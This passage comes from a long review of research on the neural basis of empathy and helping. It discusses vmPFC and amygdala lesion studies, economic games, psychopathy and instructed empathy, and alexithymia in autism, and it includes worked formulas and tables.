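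The mix of injuries could still explain why earlier studies disagree. Lockwood and colleagues cite research in which vmPFC patients were less generous and less trustworthy than other people, and one study in which they were more willing to cooperate with a group. Most of these studies had fewer than ten patients, so their averages could have depended on whether most of the damage happened to be medial or lateral. The 2024 study is also limited, because the researchers did not register their analyses in advance and the experimenters knew which participants had which injuries.

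### Learning what benefits someone else

Helping people also requires learning which actions help them. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) studied this learning in 28 vmPFC patients, 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Participants repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In some blocks the points became money for the participant, and in others money for an anonymous stranger. In the remaining blocks the points were worth nothing, so that the researchers could measure each person's general ability to learn.

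When playing for the stranger, the vmPFC patients picked the better symbol only 57% of the time, which fell just short of being significantly different from the 50% expected by guessing (p = 0.057). They did significantly better when nobody benefited, so they could learn the task. Neither comparison group showed this gap between the two conditions.

The researchers modeled learning as a running estimate of each symbol's value. In its simplest form, the estimate *Q* changes after each outcome *r* according to

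$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q)$$

where *r* is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. The difference *r* − *Q* is the prediction error, or how far the outcome departed from what the person expected. If the estimate is 0.5 and the symbol wins, a learning rate of 0.4 raises the estimate to 0.7, while a rate of 0.1 raises it only to 0.55. The best-fitting model had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises and for each recipient. After good outcomes, vmPFC patients learned more slowly for the stranger than for no one, whereas healthy people learned faster for the stranger. After disappointing outcomes, the patients learned faster for the stranger than for themselves, so a single unlucky result did more to put them off a good symbol.

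These results are harder to interpret as a loss of care than those from the squeezing task. Picking the better symbol takes no more effort than picking the worse one. Healthy people were no more accurate for the stranger than for no one, so accuracy doesn't seem to depend much on caring about the stranger. A patient who was merely indifferent should also have done equally well for the stranger and for no one, but the vmPFC patients did worse for the stranger. Something about playing for another person seems to have interfered with their learning.

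The damage also affected learning for oneself. Both comparison groups were more accurate when playing for themselves than for no one, but the vmPFC patients were not. Gueguen and colleagues suggest that these patients may respond less to the difference between real money and worthless points. That would be a general problem with reward, but in the squeezing task the patients had worked about as hard for their own money as other participants did.

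In Gueguen and colleagues' lesion map, slower learning from the stranger's wins was associated with damage to the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a medial part of the vmPFC that includes area 25. Lockwood's map of reduced helping covers some of the same tissue. However, largely the same team ran both studies and recruited from the same database of 453 neurological patients, so many people probably took part in both, and the second map is not an independent replication. The maps also differ in the lateral part of the vmPFC. Damage around area 13 was associated with relatively more work for the stranger in the squeezing task, but with relatively slower learning from the stranger's wins in the symbol task. This makes it even less likely that area 13 simply suppresses helping.

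### Giving to someone who is suffering

Both tasks involved a stranger with no particular need. Beadle and colleagues (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, gave participants a reason to feel sorry for someone. They compared eight vmPFC patients with eight patients who had damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. Each participant overheard a man on an intercom chatting about ordinary things such as playing cards, then played a money game with him. The participant then overheard a second man talking about the anniversary of his son's death, and played the same game with him. Both men were recorded actors.

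Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants made 20 offers to each man, each out of $10. All 16 people in the comparison groups offered the grieving man more in total than the first man, by $2 to $24. Of the eight vmPFC patients, four offered him less, two about the same and two more.

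Yet most of these patients recognized that the man was suffering. When asked afterward what they thought and felt about him, seven of the eight wrote words such as "sad", "sympathy" or "compassion", as did seven of the eight patients with damage elsewhere and all eight healthy people. The vmPFC patients also did not differ significantly from the others in how sympathetic they said they felt, or in noticing when a character in a story had said something socially inappropriate.

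This experiment comes closer than the others to showing people who understand but do not care, because it measured both understanding and giving in the same people. But the evidence that the patients had normal understanding and sympathy is weak. The group difference on the stories was borderline before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.05). Beadle and colleagues also tested whether the groups' sympathy ratings were close enough to count as equivalent, and could not show that they were. Patients may also be able to write "sympathy" after hearing about a dead child without feeling it, because they know what people normally feel.

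The measure of giving also has problems. Because the other player can reject an offer, people may offer more to avoid ending up with nothing. A patient could therefore have failed to raise his offers to the grieving man simply because he misjudged what the man would accept. Everyone also heard the grieving man second. Beadle and colleagues note that order made no difference in a similar experiment with healthy adults, but brain-damaged patients might react differently to playing a long game twice. A patient who keeps more money may also value the other man's welfare less or his own money more. The squeezing task distinguishes between these explanations because participants also work for their own money on separate trials.

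### Choosing to empathize

The 13 vmPFC patients whom Scheffer and colleagues tested chose to concentrate on a child refugee's feelings as often as other people did, which seems at first to contradict all this. They also found it less effortful. Healthy people rated concentrating on the child's feelings as clearly more effortful than describing the child's appearance (3.4 compared with 2.3), whereas the vmPFC patients reported little difference (2.9 compared with 2.5).

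| Study | vmPFC patients | What participants decided | Cost of choosing the other person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood and colleagues | 25 | Whether to earn money for a stranger | Physical effort | Helped less than both comparison groups |
| Gueguen and colleagues | 28 | Which symbol to pick for a stranger | None beyond attention | Learned worse for the stranger than for no one |
| Beadle and colleagues | 8 | How much to offer a grieving man | Money | Did not raise their offers |
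| Scheffer and colleagues | 13 | Whether to concentrate on someone's feelings | A little mental effort | Chose feelings as often as others did |

The conflict mostly disappears because nothing that Scheffer's participants chose could help the refugees in the pictures. A person may find other people's feelings interesting, or not mind thinking about them, and still be unwilling to work or pay for anyone's benefit. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that vmPFC patients may be as willing as others to empathize but lack the bodily reactions that normally turn empathy into concern and help. The other three experiments are compatible with this idea, though none tested it.

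The laboratory setting may also have helped the patients. Scheffer and colleagues note that such patients can perform well in structured settings and then fail to act appropriately in life. EVR, one of the best-known people with this kind of damage, was a happily married father and community leader before surgeons removed a tumor from his frontal lobes. Afterward his personality changed, he lost his respect for social conventions, and his marriage of 17 years ended in divorce. The task that Scheffer and colleagues used reminded participants on every trial that they could attend to someone's feelings, which ordinary life rarely does.

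The study found no difference, but it had only 13 patients. By a rough calculation from the published averages, vmPFC patients in general might choose to concentrate on feelings anywhere from 13 percentage points less often to 19 points more often than patients with other brain damage. A large drop in the willingness to empathize is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Beadle's study, with groups of eight, could have missed even larger differences.

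It is also unclear whether these patients understand other minds. The 2009 study found that vmPFC patients did poorly on false-belief stories, but Beadle and colleagues note that many of its patients had closed head injuries, which can spread damage widely through the brain. None of Beadle's own patients had such injuries. The squeezing task did not test perspective-taking. Gueguen's patients reported normal cognitive and affective empathy on a questionnaire, but such reports reveal little about ability. The evidence that vmPFC damage reduces costly helping is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so without impairing perspective-taking.

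### Amygdala damage and trust

The amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in each temporal lobe, is closely connected to the vmPFC. Research on its role in helping relies largely on people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic condition with fewer than 150 known cases, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How does our brain regulate generosity?* Among one group of patients, in Namaqualand, South Africa, the disease has damaged the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides of the brain and left most other tissue unharmed.

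Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013), in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, had people with this damage play a trust game. In this game, an investor sends some money to another player, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to send back. Suppose the investor starts with 10 units and sends *x*, the experimenter triples it, and the other player returns a fraction *r*. The investor ends up with

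$$10 - x + 3rx$$

so sending money pays only if the other player returns more than a third. An investor who sends 4 units ends up with 12 if half comes back and with 6 if nothing does.

People with basolateral amygdala damage sent strangers nearly twice as much as healthy people did. They did not expect to get more back, rate people as more trustworthy, or take unusual risks when no other person was involved. Van Honk and colleagues concluded that the basolateral amygdala supports calculated, self-interested choices, and that without it people choose more impulsively, which in this game meant more generously.

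A later experiment suggests that these patients also fail to learn whom to trust. Rosenberger and colleagues (2019) had five people with the damage play repeatedly with a trustworthy partner and an untrustworthy one. Healthy people adjusted their investments to each partner, but the patients did not. In a similar task without a partner, the patients learned from good outcomes but not from bad ones. Someone who can't learn from being cheated will keep investing with an untrustworthy partner, which can look like generosity.

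Something similar may happen after vmPFC damage. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* reports that vmPFC patients seemed more trusting as investors, and suggests they failed to anticipate how bad a betrayal would feel. An earlier study found no such difference, perhaps because its participants could choose only whether to trust, not how much to send. If the difference is real, vmPFC patients send strangers more money in a trust game but do less work to earn money for them.

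### Amygdala damage and social distance

In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) asked five women with this damage and 16 healthy women to divide money between themselves and other people. They used a dictator game, in which the recipient has no say and can't give anything back. Each participant named eight people and placed them on a scale of social distance from 1, for the person closest to her, to 100, for a random stranger.

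People generally give less as social distance grows, and *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* describes this decline with the formula

$$v = \frac{V}{1 + kN}$$

where *v* is the amount a person will give up for someone at distance *N*, *V* is the amount before any discounting, and *k* determines how quickly generosity falls with distance. In *Social Discounting under Risk*, the average choices in one condition fitted a *V* of about 135 and a *k* of about 0.044. The table uses these values for a close friend at distance 5 and a stranger at distance 100. It then doubles *k* or halves *V* to show what each change would do.

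| Setting | Friend (*N* = 5) | Stranger (*N* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted values (*V* = 135, *k* = 0.044) | 111 | 25 |
| Steeper discounting (*k* doubled) | 94 | 14 |
| Less generosity to everyone (*V* halved) | 55 | 12.5 |

Doubling *k* reduces generosity to the friend by 15% and to the stranger by 45%. Halving *V* halves both. The women with amygdala damage gave less overall and their generosity fell more steeply with distance, which resembles the second row more than the third. They were about as generous as healthy women to the people closest to them. This is evidence against the idea that they simply valued their own money more, because that should have reduced their gifts to close friends too. However, there were only five women, and Kalenscher writes in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* that one of them was ungenerous even to her closest friend, as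 in the third row.

*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* reports the opposite pattern in unusually altruistic people, who valued the welfare of distant others more than comparison participants did. If steep discounting reflects a lack of care for strangers, the women with amygdala damage cared less about them than most people do. But judging from the trust game, people with the same damage seem to be unusually good to strangers.

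### How one lesion can raise and lower giving

Part of the answer is that people may invest in a trust game for reasons other than generosity. They may hope for a profit, want to show trust, or fail to grasp the risk of being cheated. In a dictator game, the giver can neither profit nor be cheated. An injury that weakens the response to betrayal could therefore raise investments without raising gifts. The same injury might also make it harder to weigh a stranger's interests against one's own, which would lower gifts. Neither game measures a general level of care that the damage raises or lowers.

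The results are harder to reconcile with van Honk and colleagues' conclusion. Damage to the basolateral amygdala made people less generous to strangers in the dictator game, where calculation favors keeping everything. If the damage released generous impulses that calculation normally holds back, it should have made people more generous in this game too.

Kalenscher proposes instead that the basolateral amygdala helps people adapt their choices to the social situation, using norms, expectations and past experience. When it is damaged, he argues, people fall back on simple default strategies. In the trust game, the default might be to assume that others are trustworthy, perhaps because they learned this as children and never revised it. In the dictator game, it is to keep the money unless the recipient is very close to them. Rosenberger's finding that patients did not adapt to an untrustworthy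 partner fits the first half of this account.

The explanation can fit almost any result, which is its weakness. If the women had given strangers more in the dictator game, one could have said that their default was to share. To test the idea, researchers would have to establish each patient's default in advance and then predict her choices in a new game. They could also have the same people play both games with the same strangers, with and without the possibility of a return.

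Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, found that two people with Urbach-Wiethe disease gambled more than healthy people, whereas van Honk's participants took no unusual risks outside the trust game. The two people in the 2010 study had lost the whole amygdala on both sides, which may explain the difference. Talmi and colleagues also raise the possibility that the effects of the disease are not purely those of losing the amygdala. People are born with the condition, so their brains may have developed differently around the damage.

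People with this disease may also have trouble understanding others. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, they have difficulty recognizing emotions in facial expressions. Kalenscher and colleagues report that differences in empathy did not explain the steeper discounting, and Scheffer and colleagues mention a companion study in which patients with amygdala damage were no less willing than others to empathize. But a patient who is willing to empathize may still misread a face, and she may be less moved to help a stranger whose need she doesn't notice than a friend whose circumstances she already knows.

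We also can't assume that the amygdala alone accounts for these patients' choices. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* reports brain scans of five people with basolateral amygdala damage as they looked at threatening faces and bodies. Compared with healthy people, they had less activity in the temporal pole and more in the medial prefrontal cortex, including its ventral part (vmPFC). If the vmPFC also works differently when they decide how to divide money, their unusual giving may partly reflect changes in that region, even though the disease left it physically intact.

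## Psychopathy and empathy that appears on instruction

Textbooks often describe people with psychopathy as understanding what others feel without sharing it. Researchers usually identify the disorder with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and rates 20 traits and behaviors from 0 to 2. A total of 30 or more out of 40 commonly counts as high. Some items cover callousness and manipulation, and others cover impulsiveness and crime, so two people can have the same total but different traits.

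### Blair's account

Blair (2005) argued in *Responding to the emotions of others* that psychopathy spares theory of mind but impairs emotional responses to certain kinds of distress. Three of the four theory of mind studies he reviewed found no impairment, and the fourth used an atypical test, a rating scale. But people with psychopathy generally sweated less than others when someone else was in distress, and nearly every study found that they had trouble recognizing fearful faces. They had no trouble with angry, happy or surprised ones. Blair saw roughly the opposite pattern in autism and concluded that the two conditions doubly dissociate.

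Blair's explanation centers on the amygdala. He regards other people's fear and sadness as punishments that teach children what not to do. A child who grabs a toy and makes a playmate cry finds the crying unpleasant, and so learns to dislike grabbing. If the child's amygdala responds weakly to distress, he learns little from the crying. In support, Blair notes that people with psychopathy, like patients with amygdala damage, are poor at learning that a signal predicts something unpleasant. He also cites a study in which positive parenting, such as drawing a child's attention to a victim's distress, was linked to less antisocial behavior in most children but not in those with psychopathic tendencies.

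Blair thinks frontal damage produces a different condition from psychopathy. Patients with such damage may lash out when threatened or frustrated, whereas people with psychopathy also use aggression to get what they want.

The evidence supports the textbook claim less well than Blair suggests. He counts recognizing fear in a face as emotional empathy, but it is a form of cognitive empathy, so his own evidence includes a deficit in understanding others. A weak amygdala response also can't fully explain callousness, because people with damage to part of the amygdala sent strangers unusually large sums in the trust game.

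The deficit may extend beyond fear and sadness. In *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* (2022), 19 offenders with strong psychopathic traits watched happy, angry and disgusted faces and listened to laughter and crying. Brain regions involved in movement and touch responded less in the offenders than in healthy men to almost all of these expressions.

Other work broadly supports a split between emotion-sharing and perspective-taking. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* reports that, among 110 adults, psychopathic traits were associated with weaker sharing of emotions but not with worse perspective-taking, while autistic traits showed the reverse. Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, was separately associated with how much people shared emotions.

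### What the meta-analyses found

*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Only 43 samples, with about 4,500 people, compared groups high and low in psychopathy. The high group scored lower on affective empathy (*g* = −0.40) and, by a smaller margin, on cognitive empathy (−0.22). In 127 samples that compared antisocial groups, such as offenders, with other people, the antisocial groups instead had a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (−0.43) than in affective empathy (−0.11). Where possible, the researchers had removed people with high psychopathy from these groups.

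To see what such differences mean, suppose that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The proportion of the two curves that overlaps is then

$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|g|}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The table applies this formula to the four results and adds the share of each group that would score above the comparison group's average.

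| Group | Type of empathy | *g* | Overlap with comparison group | Share above comparison average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy | Affective | −0.40 | 84% | 34% |
| High psychopathy | Cognitive | −0.22 | 91% | 41% |
| Antisocial | Affective | −0.11 | 96% | 46% |
| Antisocial | Cognitive | −0.43 | 83% | 33% |

About a third of people high in psychopathy would report or show more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison group. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person high in psychopathy would have the lower score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. This difference is much smaller than one would expect if people high in psychopathy lacked a part that other people have.

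The contrast between the two kinds of empathy is also uncertain. If the two estimates for psychopathy came from separate samples, the gap between them would be right at the usual threshold for significance. Many comparison groups also consisted of other offenders, who tend to have poor cognitive empathy themselves. The cognitive deficit in psychopathy might therefore be considerably larger than −0.22 when measured against the general population. Adding offenders' deficits to those found in psychopathy gives −0.65 for cognitive empathy and −0.51 for affective empathy. These sums are crude because only some of the comparisons used offenders, but they show how much the textbook pattern may depend on the choice of controls.

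The results also depend on the type of measure. The cognitive deficit in psychopathy was significant on questionnaires but not on performance tasks. Utanğaç and Lander found the same pattern in 2026 with their photographs of emotions. The evidence for the affective deficit has a different weakness, because questionnaires about psychopathy and empathy overlap in content. Campos and colleagues quote the item "I do not care whom I hurt to get what I want" from a measure of callousness. Someone who agrees with it will almost inevitably score low on an empathy questionnaire. The researchers doubt that this overlap fully explains the deficit, since callous traits were also associated with lower affective empathy on performance tasks, though less strongly. Their category of affective empathy includes both personal distress and empathic concern, so a low score could mean that someone stays calm in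 a crisis, doesn't care about the victim, or both.

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used only tasks, and its result challenges the textbook claim more directly. Across 42 studies and 7,463 people, those with more psychopathic traits were worse at working out what others believed, intended or felt. The deficit did not differ between tasks about thoughts and tasks about feelings, and it remained when the researchers excluded tasks that people could solve without considering another mind.

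The two meta-analyses conflict less than they appear to. When Campos and colleagues looked at correlations in a much larger set of samples, performance tasks did show a very small association with psychopathy. A real but slight deficit could easily go undetected in a comparison of 43 samples, only about half of which used tasks, but still appear in Song's larger collection.

It is less clear why the deficit exists. Campos and colleagues suggest that antisocial groups do badly on cognitive empathy because they have trouble with planning and self-control, which people need to set aside their own point of view. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found such problems only with the impulsive and antisocial traits. Yet Song and colleagues found the larger theory-of-mind deficit with the callous and manipulative traits, so poor self-control can't explain most of it. Callous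 people may do worse because they are less able to read others, or because they don't try as hard.

### Films of hands

In 2013, Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and coworkers tested whether offenders with psychopathy could share other people's feelings if asked to. According to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013), guards brought 18 offenders from secure institutions to a brain scanner in Groningen, the Netherlands, and 26 people without psychopathy served as controls.

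Participants first watched short films in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers told them to watch as they would a favorite film. Participants then watched the films again, with instructions to empathize with one of the actors and really try to feel what that person was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants in similar ways, including slapping their hands, to find which brain regions responded when the participants were touched themselves.

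The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. During the first viewing, regions that responded to the participants' own actions, touch and emotions were less active in the offenders than in the controls. The difference shrank with the instruction to empathize. Gazzola said it "almost entirely disappeared", while the paper's abstract uses the more cautious phrase "markedly reduced".

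Blair's account and this one make different predictions. If psychopathy removed the capacity to share feelings, an experimenter's instruction should not restore it. The researchers concluded that people with psychopathy have this capacity but seldom use it unprompted. Keysers compared their empathy to a switch that is off by default, according to The Scientist. That comparison suggests deliberate control, which the experiment did not test. The offenders responded to an instruction, and nobody knows whether they turn empathy on and off for their own purposes in daily life.

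*Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity of Vicarious Neural Pain Responses in Psychopathy* found something similar in a smaller sample, using a more specific measure. In the study, 21 people from the community felt painful pressure and watched live video of a stranger receiving it. The researchers compared the pattern of activity in the left anterior insula on the two occasions, rather than only its overall strength. In people with more psychopathic traits, the patterns for their own pain and the stranger's were less alike. After a prompt to empathize, this association no longer appeared.

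### Seeing what someone else sees

Perspective-taking may also depend on whether anyone asks for it. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* describes the dot task, in which a cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on the walls. Sometimes the participant and the figure can see the same number of dots, and sometimes a dot is behind the figure's back. On each trial, participants report how many dots either they themselves or the figure can see.

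Suppose the participant can see two dots and the figure only one. Most people are slow to report the figure's count, because their own view interferes. They are also slow to report their own count, even though the figure's view is irrelevant. This second delay suggests that people unintentionally register what someone else can see.

Lindsey Drayton, Arielle Baskin-Sommers and coworkers gave the task to prisoners in 2018. Those with psychopathy had much less interference than usual from the figure's view but the usual amount from their own, so they were not simply better than other prisoners at ignoring distractions. They could take the figure's perspective accurately when the task required it (Medical Xpress, 2018).

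The task is limited as evidence about other minds because a figure that faces left may draw attention to the left, as an arrow would, and people could be slower for that reason alone. Working out which dots someone can see is also very different from noticing that she is frightened. Still, the result matches what Meffert's team found for feelings. In both experiments, the difference between people with and without psychopathy was clearest when nobody had told them to consider another person.

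### When instructions do not help

In *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking*, Deming, Dargis and colleagues (2020) tested 94 male prisoners on a task in which they were always told what to do. The prisoners saw pictures of two people interacting, with one person's face hidden behind a shape. On half of the trials they chose which of two emotional faces belonged there, and on the other half they matched the shape.

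Psychopathy scores were unrelated to prisoners' overall performance on the emotion task, relative to the shape task, and to their overall brain activity during the emotion task. But prisoners with higher scores were less accurate when the hidden person was afraid, sad or happy than when the scene was neutral. They also had less activity in several brain regions, including the left anterior insula, but only for fear. So a deficit in recognizing some emotions remained even when the task required perspective-taking.

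This deficit could still reflect low effort. The prisoners could earn money for good performance in two of the four runs. Comparing these with the unpaid runs might have shown whether payment removed the deficit, but the main analyses combined them. The study also had only 14 trials for each emotion and no group from outside prison.

Deming and colleagues propose that psychopathy impairs reasoning about what people feel but not about what they believe. If so, the textbook claim would be partly right. However, Song's meta-analysis found similar deficits in both, which is evidence against the proposal.

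Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) challenge Meffert's conclusion most directly in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of painful injuries and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. When the 37 prisoners with high psychopathy scores imagined themselves in pain, the brain regions that usually respond to pain became active. When they imagined someone else in pain, the response was abnormal, and prisoners with more callous and manipulative traits had less activity in the amygdala and insula.

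Among the high scorers, these traits also went with increased activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*. Some of them may have enjoyed the thought of another person's pain, but this activity alone can't establish that, because the ventral striatum responds to many things besides pleasure.

*Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* (2024) found a similar contrast in 100 female students. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a brain response that is a sign of sustained attention to something that matters to the viewer. The more callous students had a weaker response to pictures of injuries when they imagined the injuries happening to someone else, but not when they imagined them happening to themselves.

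| Study | People tested | Instruction | Result under instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meffert and coworkers | 18 offenders, 26 controls | Feel what the actor feels | Group difference much smaller |
| *Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity* | 21 adults | Empathize with a stranger in pain | No association with psychopathic traits |
| Drayton and coworkers | Prisoners | Report what the figure sees | Accurate |
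| Deming and colleagues | 94 prisoners | Identify a hidden person's emotion | Less accurate for fear, sadness and happiness |
| Decety and colleagues | 121 prisoners | Imagine another person in pain | Abnormal response |
| *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking* | 100 students | Imagine another person in pain | Weaker response with more callousness |

The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Meffert's participants were told to feel what an actor felt, while Decety's were told to imagine that someone else was in pain, which a person can do purely intellectually. Decety and colleagues also compared two instructed conditions without including free viewing, so their study can't show whether the instruction narrowed the gap. An instruction could reduce the deficit a good deal without removing it, which would be compatible with most of the results in the table.

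Combining different traits into one score may also hide differences between them. The review of neuroimaging describes a study in which callous and manipulative traits were associated with weaker insula responses to others' pain, while impulsive and antisocial traits were associated with stronger responses in some part of the brain. Two groups with the same average score could therefore give different results because they have different mixes of these traits.

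### Brain activity, effort and feeling

The studies by Meffert and Decety use brain activity to infer whether people share a feeling. The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021) calls Meffert's interpretation "somewhat speculative" for this reason. A region that responds when someone slaps your hand may also respond when you look closely at a hand or remember being slapped. The offenders may have watched the films more carefully once they had a task, which would raise activity in the same regions without making them feel anything for the actor.

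Such activity has some connection to helping, at least in people without psychopathy. In Ioumpa (2023), participants could give up money to help someone they saw in pain. When a face conveyed the pain, they gave more on trials when the insula and two other pain-related regions were more active. But no one has shown that activity which appears only on instruction is also connected to helping, and it may not be if people produce it merely to satisfy an experimenter.

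The researchers also can't check whether participants followed the instruction. An offender who ignored it would appear less able to empathize than he is. Another might concentrate hard on the films to make a good impression, and his scan could look normal for reasons unrelated to empathy. Everyone watched the films without the instruction first, because people can't easily forget being told to empathize. As a result, the effect of the instruction can't be fully separated from the effect of seeing the films again. The controls may also have had less room to increase their response if they were already empathizing the first time.

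The sample was also small. In a single comparison of 18 people with 26, a true difference of half a standard deviation would fail to reach significance about six times in ten. This matters most for the second viewing, where the conclusion depends on the groups being similar. The data don't show whether offenders respond almost normally when asked to empathize or still respond noticeably less.

More recent work on understanding other minds is also inconclusive. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), 92 healthy adults answered questions about what characters in a film were thinking and feeling. Those who scored higher on meanness, a trait close to callousness, were less likely to read too much into the characters' behavior. This alone doesn't show that they are especially good at interpreting others, as PsyPost suggests they may be, because someone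 who rarely thinks about other minds will also rarely overinterpret them.

### Ability, habit and care

In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, Keysers and Gazzola distinguish the ability to empathize from the tendency to do so. Most tests of empathy measure ability, because researchers tell participants to consider someone else. A man may recognize that his sister is upset whenever someone asks him, yet talk about himself all evening because he doesn't think to consider how she feels.

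If people with psychopathy can share other people's feelings when asked, the brain regions involved are at least partly intact, and something else must explain why they don't usually do it. The cause might still be a localized fault, such as an amygdala that fails to direct attention toward signs of distress, or it might be a lack of interest in other people, with no part of the brain damaged. A study that measures only spontaneous responses can't distinguish these explanations, and would make both look like a missing capacity for empathy.

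Low empathy may result from low care rather than cause it. People tend to focus on what matters to them, so someone who doesn't mind whether strangers suffer has little reason to imagine their suffering. Keysers and Gazzola suggest that the tendency to empathize may predict whether someone will make a sacrifice to help better than the ability does. The psychopathy experiments described here didn't test this, because participants never had to give anything up for another person. Researchers could let offenders pay to spare a stranger pain, once after free viewing and once after an instruction to empathize. If they paid more after the instruction, their indifference would be at least partly due to not using an ability they have. If the instruction increased their brain responses but not their payments, sharing a feeling on request would be separate from caring about the person who has it.

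## Autism, alexithymia and which of them weakens empathy

Researchers often describe autism as the mirror image of psychopathy, as Blair did. According to the review *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch*, autistic people have more difficulty working out what others think. In the usual contrast, they share other people's feelings as much as anyone does. If this account and the textbook account of psychopathy were both true, the two groups would show a double dissociation between perspective-taking and affective empathy. The evidence only partly supports the textbook account of psychopathy, so the case for a double dissociation depends heavily on whether affective empathy is intact in autism.

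Many studies have found that autistic people report sharing other people's feelings less than non-autistic people do. According to the alexithymia hypothesis, the cause is alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, rather than autism itself. Estimates suggest that about half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about 5% of other people. The hypothesis is based on the assumption that people use the same brain regions to represent their own feelings and other people's, so someone who can't identify their own sadness will also have trouble sharing a friend's.

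### Watching someone close in pain

In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia*, Bird, Silani and colleagues (2010) tested this hypothesis in 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic men. They first screened a larger pool of volunteers so that both groups would include men with low, medium and high alexithymia. The groups did not differ significantly in alexithymia, age or IQ.

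All but four of the men brought someone they were close to, usually a partner, relative or friend. The other four could not, so a researcher they already knew took that role. The participant lay in a brain scanner with the other person seated beside it, and a mirror let him see both their hands. The color of an arrow on a screen showed which of them was about to receive an electric shock, and its brightness showed whether the shock would be painful or mild. After each shock he rated how unpleasant it was, on a scale the other person could not see.

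Because the study used arrows, participants did not have to read faces. Some autistic people look less at other people's eyes, so in a test based on faces, a missed expression might look like a lack of empathy. Scanning also avoided relying on people with alexithymia to describe their feelings, which they find difficult.

The researchers measured how much more active the left anterior insula was when the other person was about to receive a painful shock than a mild one. They chose this spot because it had responded to both people's own pain and another person's in two earlier experiments. In both groups, men with more alexithymia had a weaker response (the correlation was −0.51 in the autistic men and −0.54 in the others). After adjusting for alexithymia, the researchers found no difference between the groups in the insula. Elsewhere in the brain, the autistic men had a weaker response only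 in the visual cortex.

Adjusting for alexithymia would remove the effect of autism itself if alexithymia scores simply reflected how strongly autistic someone is. Bird and colleagues checked for this by comparing the scores with ratings of autistic behavior from a standard observation. The ratings were unrelated to both alexithymia and the insula response.

The researchers in this experiment matched the groups on alexithymia, so they did not expect a group difference, although later papers sometimes describe them as finding one that disappeared once alexithymia was taken into account. They did expect a difference in representative samples, because alexithymia is more common in autistic people. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* (Raman, Ringold and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lassalle and coworkers found this pattern.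 The autistic group had less activity in the anterior insula and several other regions while empathizing with pain, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for alexithymia.

The 2010 sample was too small to show that autism has no effect of its own. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 18 people with 18 would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The correlation for autistic men is also imprecise, with a plausible range of −0.05 to −0.79. Alexithymia was unrelated to how unpleasant participants said they found the other person's pain. Bird and colleagues speculate that men with alexithymia knew which answer people would expect. These men may also have minded the pain as much as anyone, despite their weaker insula response.

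Bird and colleagues did not test theory of mind, so their experiment shows at most half of a dissociation. They proposed comparing four groups, autistic and non-autistic people with and without alexithymia, on tests of both theory of mind and empathy. *Theory of Mind is not Theory of Emotion* comes close to this design. Its 19 autistic and 23 non-autistic participants had similar levels of alexithymia. Autism was associated with poorer theory of mind, and alexithymia with poorer performance on emotional tasks. However, the paper argues that choosing words for photographs of eyes tests emotion recognition. The result therefore separates two forms of perspective-taking, as in the 2009 lesion study, rather than separating perspective-taking from sharing feelings.

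### How a co-occurring trait creates a group difference

Suppose people without alexithymia score 100 on a test of affective empathy and people with it score 80, and that autism makes no difference to either score. The table shows the results for groups of 100 people when half of the autistic group and 5% of the non-autistic group have alexithymia.

| Group | People scoring 100 | People scoring 80 | Group average |
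|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Non-autistic | 95 | 5 | 99 |

The autistic group scores nine points lower on average, although an autistic and a non-autistic person with the same alexithymia status would get identical scores. In general,

$$\text{gap} = (p_A - p_N)\,\delta$$

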